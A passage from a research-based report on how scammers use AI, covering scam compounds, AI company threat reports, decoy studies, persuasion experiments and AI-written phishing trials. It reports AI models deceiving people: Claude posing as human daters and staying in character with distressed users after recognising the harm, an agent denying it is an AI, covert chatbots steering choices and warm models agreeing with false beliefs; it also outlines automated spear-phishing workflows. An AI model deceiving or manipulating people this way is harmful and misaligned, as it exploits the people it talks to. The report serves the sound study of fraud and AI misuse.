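Other countries' figures also make a single cause less likely. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre recorded losses of about A$2.0 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter less than the year before. The Singapore Police Force recorded at least S$1.1 billion that year, about 70% more than in 2023. The totals are hard to compare because the Australian one combines reports to several organisations and the Singaporean one comes from police reports. But criminals targeting either country could use the same language models, and losses still moved in opposite directions, so local conditions outweighed whatever AI added in at least one of the two.

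The FBI's AI count cannot yet show a trend, because IC3 did not use the label in 2024. An increase in 2026 could mean that more scammers are using AI, or that more victims have heard of voice cloning and mention it when they complain.

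## Evidence from inside scam operations

Scammers know whether a person or a language model wrote their messages, but victims rarely do. Researchers have interviewed some scam workers, and AI companies have read what others typed into their chatbots. A team at the University of California San Diego built decoy victims and waited for scammers to write to them.

### Who works in a compound

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 held more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. To protect the interviewees, they took notes instead of making recordings. Two researchers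 separately sorted the same interviews by theme and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement). This makes a careless reading of the notes less likely, but it doesn't correct for the people missing from the sample, such as workers still in captivity.

The team identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, including converted casinos and apartment blocks. The Thai military showed reporters around one at O'Smach, on the border with Cambodia, that covers about 197 acres and held some 10,000 workers (Wu, 2026, *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border*).

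The managers of a scam compound often provide offices, food and lodging to several scam companies at once and secure protection from local authorities. Papers left behind at one site, described in Reuters' *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026), fit this account. The managers there charged the companies several thousand dollars a month in rent. They barred food deliveries, which could bring in outsiders, and forbade workers to walk around shirtless or engage in unspecified "illegal activity".

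Fortune (2025) reports that workers usually work 12 to 16 hours a day. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers threatened workers with violence if they missed their quotas, and kept them in debt by overcharging for basic amenities and, in one case, charging a fee for "breathing seaside air".

To find out how companies divide the work, the researchers mapped a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors had sketched and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. About 260 people (87%) worked on contact and trust-building, and the remaining 13% handled extraction, money laundering, technical systems and overall management. The researchers apply the 87% to scam labour in general, which one division can't support. The split between these roles is better established, because insiders from many places said that low-level workers do the chatting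 and senior staff take the money.

New workers need no experience. They get scripts to copy and paste, along with lessons in giving the target "emotional value" and in using a popular personality test to manipulate people. Their team keeps targets who both have money and seem easy to manipulate, with signs such as loneliness, eagerness for connection and little scepticism. This selection complicates research on victims, who may be lonelier than other people partly because scammers favour lonely targets.

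The technology is cheap compared with all this labour. One trafficking victim had heard from a team leader that a ready-made copy of a trading website cost a little over $200.

### What the workers use AI for

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it mostly to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone, such as that of an "upper-class professional", to translate messages, and to write replies based on the victim's latest messages or the whole conversation. Managers, who feared surveillance by the Chinese government, told them to avoid Chinese models.

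At least three-quarters of the 34 also described face-swapping, which workers used in short video calls to "verify" that the person in the photographs existed. The 34 were unanimous about ChatGPT, which makes it hard to believe that its use was unusual. This doesn't prove that every scam company uses it, because the 34 were not a random sample and some may have worked for the same organisations.

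Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, and these were mostly trials. Some operations had a model write many versions of the opening "wrong number" text, or shared a collection of requests that had worked well. In others, a single worker used AI to answer several victims at once. This last practice could change a compound's staffing the most, because each worker can handle more targets without anyone having to trust the software to work alone.

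None of the insiders described handing extraction to AI. Extraction is brief compared with the weeks of chat before it, and a mistake can waste all that work. The senior specialist has to improvise when the victim hesitates, while also managing the fake trading platform and the movement of the money. Based on how insiders explained the current arrangement, Gressel and colleagues predict that people will keep this job even if software takes over the chatting.

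### What OpenAI found in scammers' accounts

The user accounts that AI companies investigate are a more exact record of how scammers use AI than anyone's memory, but they may not show whether the victim paid.

OpenAI's most detailed case is Klub Romantis, the fake dating agency for Indonesian men, which the company's investigators call operation "Date Bait". Once a man had moved to Telegram, the software and workers playing the receptionist made the conversation more romantic and sexual, then invited him to join a dating platform, LoveCode or SexAction. The platform showed him "available girls" beside a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating made-up clients on completing missions and winning prizes. A human "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him for payments. One "mission" was to pay to support a "chosen girl" in a competition.

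For the final "kill", the workers invented charges such as a "verification deposit". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error and promised him a bonus of nearly twice that amount afterwards. OpenAI converts the payment to $12,000, but at about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200.

The smaller figure also fits the rest of the case better. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the workers' messages suggest income of thousands of dollars a day. If the network took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, the average loss would be $500. Taking modest sums from many people should be profitable when conversations cost little to run. But the income figure comes from the scammers, who may have exaggerated to impress their supervisors.

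The network also used ChatGPT for much of its office work. Staff used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of departments such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". They also used it to produce daily reports listing each target and the amount they hoped to take in the "kill". At least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

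The recovery scam that OpenAI calls "False Witness" used six fake law firms. The scammers advertised to people who had already lost money, and their websites showed photos of lawyers that were apparently copied from social media or generated with AI. The same "attorney" was sometimes listed at several firms. On a site that imitated the FBI's complaint centre, the button for filing a complaint opened a Telegram chat with an impostor.

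In these chats, the scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and has no role in consumer fraud. They then asked for a consultation fee, the "service fee" or a deposit to activate an account, and told victims to pay in cryptocurrency and send a screenshot as proof. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style, though the forged documents are the most striking use of AI in this case.

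A victim could have uncovered the fraud by checking the firms' state bar licences or street addresses. OpenAI's investigators could not find the licences, and some of the addresses do not appear to exist. But according to the FBI, the scammers exploited victims' emotional state and their desire to recover the money quickly. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm have issued public warnings about the scheme. These warnings provide evidence from outside OpenAI that the scheme was operating, and most company case files lack such outside evidence. Victims apparently lost thousands of dollars each, but the only source for these amounts is the scammers' messages.

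Scammers' accounts also contain evidence of crimes against the workers. OpenAI places the Cambodian network from its July 2026 report in or around Poipet, a city that journalists have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network's users wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. They also recorded employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI reports that staff at another scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and that some asked what penalties they would face if police caught them. These records support what survivors told Gressel and colleagues about debt and coercion, and the people who typed them had no reason to expect an outsider to read them.

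OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. It probably undercounts the scammers more than the people checking for scams, because a scammer asking for a translation of "good morning" is harder to recognise than someone asking whether a text message is a scam.

### AI tools sold to scammers

Some scammers use AI through products built by other people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, whose operators marketed it for romance scams. Some of those users may not have been scammers. The bot offered a choice of AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. It could generate images for dating profiles and write in several languages, for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. The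 advertising shows what the sellers thought scammers wanted, but it doesn't show that the replies worked better than a person's.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests a wider market for AI scam tools. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that a network of companies in several countries had built leading AI models into the software scammers use. It worked with the Associated Press to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then examined two sets of tools they used, 007TG and KT Smart Translation, including the source code and the companies behind them.

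Such products make it harder for AI companies to measure misuse. A worker using a translation tool may never open an account with the company whose model does the translating, so that company might see only a software business sending many ordinary messages.

### A dating network staffed mostly by AI

The most automated case so far is the network of fake dating apps that Anthropic described in September 2026. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages.

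That comes to nearly 170,000 messages a day. A person sending one message a minute for 14 hours would send 840, so matching that output would take about 200 people working every day. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 people working on contact and trust-building.

The apps still relied on many people, more than 1,500 if the ratio of three bots to each human worker held throughout the network. Besides appearing on video calls, these workers followed users back on social media to make the apps seem authentic. Their typing was partly automated, with another company's model suggesting three replies and the worker tapping one. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow.

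The studio targeted users in the United States, who could not tell which profiles were real. Sending messages used up an allowance, and users then had to buy coins to continue. The software also generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, however, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning before replying. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and the model still answered them in character. Anthropic's account is more credible because the company has little to gain from publishing this about its own product. It does not report how much users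 spent.

The case also shows that one AI company may see only a small part of an operation. Claude held the conversations, but the studio used other companies' models to suggest the workers' replies, score the attractiveness of faces and create profile pictures. A company that supplied only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud.

### Decoys that talk to scammers

Interviews and account records leave out most of the conversation between scammer and target. For *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) used CHATTERBOX, a system in which language models pose as potential victims, to collect these conversations. The team invented 37 people, aged from their thirties to their seventies, with life stories, daily routines and artificial selfies, and opened accounts for them on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts liked and shared popular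 posts but never wrote to anyone first.

When a stranger wrote to one of the fictional characters, a researcher judged whether the message looked like the start of a scam and, if so, sent a stock greeting. A language model then took over the conversation. Its replies fit the local time where its character supposedly lived, so it would not say good morning in the evening, and it apologised after long silences. Researchers had to approve the early replies, every selfie and every move to another app, and they checked each conversation again after every ten messages from the scammer.

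Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 accounts made contact, and the system talked to 568 of them. Excluding the shortest exchanges, conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days. The longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. The scammers sent about twice as many messages as the decoys, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to build trust.

In an earlier trial conversation, a scammer who claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician complimented "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, on his Truth Social posts, and after five days asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram. Daily messages about meals and exercise followed. When Jason mentioned his bedtime, the scammer claimed to go to bed at about the same time. The scammer mentioned reading about Bitcoin in a magazine, and on the twelfth day pressed him to install a trading app. The researchers stopped replying after 28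 days, and the scammer wrote, "I'm very worried about you". The beautician persona resembles one in the beauty industry that a survivor in Myanmar had described to Gressel and colleagues, although one match could be a coincidence.

In the conversations, scammers typically mentioned another messaging app after 11 messages and gave a phone number after 24. They asked to switch apps in 63% of conversations, and a third of all conversations moved to WhatsApp. Payment details usually came after 70 messages or more.

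A separate language model identified the techniques scammers used to build trust:

| Technique | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Friendliness and compliments | 95.7% |
| Shared background or identity | 78.5% |
| Appeals to trust and kindness | 68.0% |
| Convincing technical or situational detail | 38.1% |
| Claims of authority | 12.9% |
| Building on earlier commitments | 11.5% |
| Favours that invite a return | 7.7% |
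| Scarcity or urgency | 6.7% |
| Claims that others are doing it | 2.3% |

Someone watching only for pressure and threats would have missed the scam in most of these chats. However, the researchers had deliberately excluded scams that open with an urgent demand, and most of the conversations ended before the scammer asked for money. OpenAI's investigators, who also saw messages from the extraction stage, found plenty of urgency there.

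Some scammers tried to lower suspicion by raising the subject of fraud themselves. One complained about people who try to scam others out of gift cards and asked whether the decoy had met any. Many asked whether the decoy was a real person, and scammers requested a selfie in a fifth of conversations. Their efforts to personalise the chat were sometimes clumsy. For example, one regularly sent a baseball fan from Baltimore news about the Ravens, the city's American football team.

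The researchers occasionally caught a scammer using AI. One sent the decoy a request to improve a sentence about sincere communication, apparently pasted into the wrong window. Of the 13 audio clips the scammers sent, four were AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk, and the rest were genuine recordings. These cases can't show how often scammers used AI to write, because a message polished with a language model and pasted correctly leaves no such trace.

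CHATTERBOX gives a good picture of how scammers approach English-speaking users of two social networks, but it can't measure how well their methods work, because no real victims took part. The 568 accounts may belong to fewer than 568 scammers, since one worker can run several. The system could not make voice or video calls, so it may have lost the scammers who checked their targets most carefully.

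### How far automation has gone

By late 2026, investigators had documented AI doing most of the contact and trust-building in at least one large operation, but had not published a case in which AI ran a romance-baiting scam from the first message to the transfer of the victim's savings.

The dating apps could automate so much partly because users paid a little at a time to keep talking, so the studio didn't need a skilled person to talk them into one large payment. Klub Romantis asked for larger sums and used human mentors to get them. The compounds seek the largest sums, and insiders said senior staff there handled taking the money. This limited evidence suggests that scams seeking more money from each victim still depend more on people.

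Gressel and colleagues expect scam compounds to replace workers with AI as police and armies close them, because raids can't free or arrest software. According to Fortune, Myanmar's military announced in October 2025 that it had shut down KK Park, one of the best-known compounds. But gangs can also move their workers to another building, and no published case shows a gang replacing a closed compound with AI.

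A more automated scam could exist without appearing in any of these sources. The insiders' accounts of AI end in 2025, and AI companies can't see what criminals do with open-weight models on their own machines. Holding a long conversation does not seem to be the main obstacle to automating scams. CHATTERBOX kept professional scammers talking for weeks, and at its busiest its language model cost about $2 a day, but researchers were supervising it and the scammers had a financial reason to overlook oddities. Experiments such as the week-long one that Gressel and colleagues ran can test whether people who aren't hoping for money come to trust an AI agent.

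OpenAI's investigators also doubt that AI-written messages are what makes a scam succeed. In their February 2026 report, they judged that how scammers reach their targets, such as by mass text messages or targeted advertisements, plays a significant role however much AI the operation uses. Klub Romantis's advertisements seem to have been a key reason men responded to it. The report's most direct evidence comes from a political influence campaign. Some of the campaign's AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

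Views are a poor measure of how much victims paid. OpenAI concedes that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably, and it has an interest in finding that its product made little difference. Still, even a persuasive chatbot earns scammers nothing until somebody replies, and platforms that sell advertisements or host accounts can interrupt a scam at that point, whether or not it uses AI. Scammers can also use AI to improve their reach. The operators of one investment scam, very likely run from Nigeria, asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media advertisements to find wealthy people in Latin America.

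## Experiments on trust and persuasion in conversation

During the trust-building stage of a long scam, the scammer mostly has to seem interested in the target's life. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this convincingly, and whether people who come to trust the models then comply with their requests.

### How a model without feelings sounds warm

A language model learns to reply sympathetically from its training text. Developers often strengthen this tendency by training the model on people's ratings of its replies. People tend to like agreement and reassurance, so the model can learn to please users even when that makes its replies less accurate.

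A small amount of extra training can make a model noticeably warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, after rewriting the chatbots' replies in a more caring tone without changing the content. After two passes through these conversations, the models wrote much more like a friend than a stranger.

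The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and the gap reached 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, their accuracy did not fall, so the warmth itself seems responsible. None of the questions concerned investments, but the result suggests that a warm model may be least likely to correct someone who is unhappy and wrongly believes an offer is safe.

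In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot when it seemed warmer, more competent or more empathetic. Warmth had the largest effect, nearly twice that of competence.

A chatbot seems more caring when its software stores the user's personal details. It is also always available, unlike a human friend, who has to work and sleep.

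Yet people can feel close to a partner that remembers nothing about them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany take turns answering questions with a partner by text for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from a file, some written by six real students and the rest by a language model in the voices of six invented students. On emotionally deeper questions, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones.

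The researchers had predicted the opposite. They attribute the result to the model's characters disclosing more, using more words about themselves, their feelings and other people. The model never saw what the participants wrote, so personal attention can't explain the result. But the real students couldn't respond to their partners either, and people may do that better than the model. Another six students might also have disclosed more.

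Participants who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, although they still developed some closeness. A scammer who uses a model to build a relationship therefore has a strong reason to pass it off as a person.

### A week of texting with a hidden AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could keep up that pretence for a week. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

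An ordinary chatbot would have revealed that it was an AI by answering instantly in long, polished paragraphs. The researchers added software that kept a record of earlier days, restarted the conversation after a silence, went offline at night and made the messages read like casual texting. The agent also followed their instruction to deny being an AI.

At the end of the week, participants rated their trust in each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI averaged 3.78 and the human partners 3.31, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). If participants trusted both equally, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004). The AI also scored higher on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, but that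 difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.076). Someone about to send money needs to believe the partner is reliable as well as kind, and 22 participants were too few to tell whether people found the AI more reliable.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked.

This result is less certain than the one on trust. The percentages correspond to about 10 of the 22 participants installing the AI's app and about 4 installing the human's, and the researchers give no p-value for the difference. Every participant received both requests, so the right test compares each person's two decisions. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the p-value would be about 0.03. If none of them did, it would be about 0.18. The published percentages don't show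 how many people installed both.

The requests also differed. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that its persona claimed to have worked on. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. But some people may have installed the AI's app as a favour to its supposed developer, or because it sounded more useful. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have separated the effect of the app from that of the partner.

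The human partners were a weak substitute for professional scammers. According to the paper, they were people from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training and texted as part of their regular work, although Greenberg's article describes the human texter as an expert in romance scams. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. They may have preferred its company, or it may only have been more available than a person with other things to do, but either would benefit a scammer.

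Participants who became suspicious were easy to reassure. One found his partner's answers so caring that he asked directly whether the partner was an AI. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. According to Greenberg, only one participant realized during the week that a partner was an AI.

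Once the researchers revealed that one of the two conversation partners was an AI, however, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which makes warning signs look obvious. Still, guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained usable clues. Participants had little reason to look for them until they learned that an AI was involved.

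The study also can't show how many strangers would have kept replying, because most participants came from a university community and they had agreed to chat every day. Ten people withdrew for reasons such as lack of time or interest. In a real scam, they would have been targets who stopped answering. Installing an app is free, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would hand over money.

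The researchers ran the test in early 2025, mainly with a Claude model that is no longer available. Anthropic told Greenberg that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers conversations that include the request to invest, which are easier to recognise as scams than the weeks of friendly chat before the request.

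### AI against skilled persuaders

Much larger experiments have compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

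| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. Their average result rose only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

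The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to similar limits on length and speed. Before that, it had been sending replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the different groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

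An AI posing as a friend can't use this advantage freely, because people don't send a new acquaintance a 300-word reply within a second. The agent in the week-long study sent short messages with pauses. If it did outperform the humans it was compared with, the cause was probably its attentiveness, which several participants praised, rather than the amount of information it supplied.

The comparison may also underestimate real scammers. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human replies, but workers in scam compounds paste from prepared scripts. Even so, an AI that only equals a champion debater could be valuable to a gang that would otherwise have to train and supervise hundreds of people.

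In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence that a chatbot can persuade people to give away real money. But the amount was tiny, the charity was famous and the participants had only just received the bonus, so it is much weaker evidence that a chatbot can persuade people to put their savings into an unknown trading platform.

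Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision. This fading matters less to a scammer than to a political campaign, because the scammer needs the victim's confidence only until the money arrives and can renew it with daily messages.

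### When the chatbot hides its aim

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to argue its case, whereas Hackenburg's could do so from the first message. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

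The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question measure, the covert persuasion did produce a small shift, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covert assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion. When it did raise the policy, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Raising it more often might not have persuaded people much more, because those whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities to do so were no more persuaded than the rest.

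Hidden persuasion works better when the conversation is about the subject it targets. Earlier in the same project, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and secretly gave some of them an assistant slanted in its favour. These participants' attitudes shifted about five times as much as in the basic-income test, and part of the shift remained three weeks later.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, little more than chance. A chatbot told to promote those titles raised the share to 61.2%. When the researchers also told it to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7%, and fewer than 15% of those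 shoppers reported noticing any bias. The effect remained large because everybody had come to talk about books. The stakes were low, though, and roughly two-thirds of all participants took a dollar when offered one in place of the book they had chosen.

The 1-point result doesn't show that covert AI would fail in a scam. The political assistant had to wait for users to raise a suitable topic, whereas a romance-baiting persona can bring up investing at any time and return to it every day. The persona hides its identity and purpose but makes its request openly. Its influence also depends on a relationship the victim thinks is real, while the voters knew they were using an AI assistant in a study.

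A cheap automated scam can also profit when very few people pay, so scammers don't need to persuade the average person. Velez and colleagues measured average opinions, so we can't tell from their results whether a few people would have been unusually easy to persuade.

The 21-point result doesn't predict success in fraud either, because changing an answer in a survey costs nothing and is easy to reverse.

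### Choices about money and personal problems

Other researchers have studied advice that could harm the person who takes it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems about purchases or personal conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. The agent was neutral for some participants and secretly tried to steer others towards a harmful choice.

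In the financial problems, participants made a harmful switch in 61.4% of cases with the agent that had a hidden goal, compared with 28.3% with the neutral agent. The paper's abstract gives the neutral figure as 35.8%. This discrepancy is unexplained, but the gap between the agents is large with either figure. In the personal problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful, but they had little reason to question the advice because their own money and relationships were not at risk.

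A third version of the agent had a list of established psychological tactics, but it did not cause more harmful switches than the agent that had only a hidden goal. A scammer may therefore gain little from specialised knowledge of manipulation if the model can already argue persuasively for whatever it is promoting.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found something similar in a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the British version) between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to favour one fund, or read cards that favoured it. Those who talked to the AI were more likely to switch to the fund it promoted and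 to stake a small bonus (£1 in Britain) on their final plan.

Neither fund was a fraud, and staking the bonus shows confidence in a plan more than obedience to the AI. The AI's advantage over the cards was largest for finance, smaller for public policy and smallest for health supplements, where one version of the AI strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country does not reliably predict how the same approach would work elsewhere.

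Akbulut and colleagues also compared an AI given only a hidden goal with one told to use manipulative tactics. In the policy discussions, 8.8% of the first AI's replies contained such tactics, compared with 30.3% of the second's, yet the two changed people's minds at similar rates. People were less likely to go along with the AI in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have put people off, or the AI may have turned to them when someone was already resisting. When Sabour's agent could choose its tactics, it rarely used guilt and relied much more on making the conversation pleasant.

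## Experiments with phishing emails and cloned voices

Phishing emails and calls from supposed relatives have to work within minutes or hours, without the weeks of friendly conversation that romance-baiting scams involve, so parts of them are easier to test. Researchers have sent people simulated phishing emails and counted the clicks, and have played cloned voices to listeners and asked who was speaking.

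### Emails that AI tailors to one person

Most phishers send everybody the same message. In spear phishing, the sender researches one person and writes to them about their own work or interests, which used to take a lot of human time.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment with 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities. They gave their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing emails. For each person in the groups sent AI-written emails, an AI agent searched the web, usually read two to five pages, such as a personal website or staff profile, and summarised the person's projects, interests and colleagues. A language model then used this profile to write an email, for example proposing a collaboration on the topic of a recent paper. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88%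 of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. Ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until it passed spam filters, had a click rate of 12%. The rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the AI's emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same figures.

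The equal scores are weak evidence that AI matches experts. With groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 27 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Personalisation seemed to help the AI. Among people who explained their decision, about 40% in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

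In a much larger trial, phishing emails written by AI did much worse than those written by a skilled person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software started with only an employee's email address and searched the web for it. Open-weight models then extracted information about the person from the first five results, condensed it into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. For comparison, a researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes looking up each of 100 employees and two minutes writing to them. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails.

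| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues give a click rate of 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails because they divide clicks by emails sent. They conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect, because everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who received a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information. Depending on how much information was available, between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked on the AI-written version and between 3.3% and 6.1% on the hand-written one. Measured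 against this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8.

The AI's personalised emails were less effective on employees with the most material online, who clicked on 6.3% of them, half the rate of other employees and hardly above their own rate for generic emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift towards general topics, losing the details that make an email convincing. People with a large public profile may also receive more unsolicited invitations and be better at ignoring them.

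The expert's lead agrees with an earlier study of 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). As Czybik and colleagues summarise it, up to 79% clicked on emails that people had written using psychological techniques, compared with up to 44% for emails by GPT-4. But neither result shows how well the best current models would do. The models in the German trial were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief side test. Even so, the small models' computing cost only about 29 cents per click, while the expert needed about 29 minutes of work per click.

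The click rates of 54% and 10% come from very different situations. The volunteers in 2024 had just signed up for emails matched to their interests, whereas the university had warned its staff a week earlier and told them to delete anything suspicious. Click rates also vary widely with the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a field experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but 37.3% clicked on a message that threatened their course registration. A test with one story therefore can't give a general success rate for AI-written phishing.

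### Emails to older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters, and one of its journalists helped recruit and interview 108 older volunteers. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Each received one to three emails written by chatbots, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the study.

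Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails. The counts by model, which add up to 269, were as follows.

| Source of the email | Emails | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
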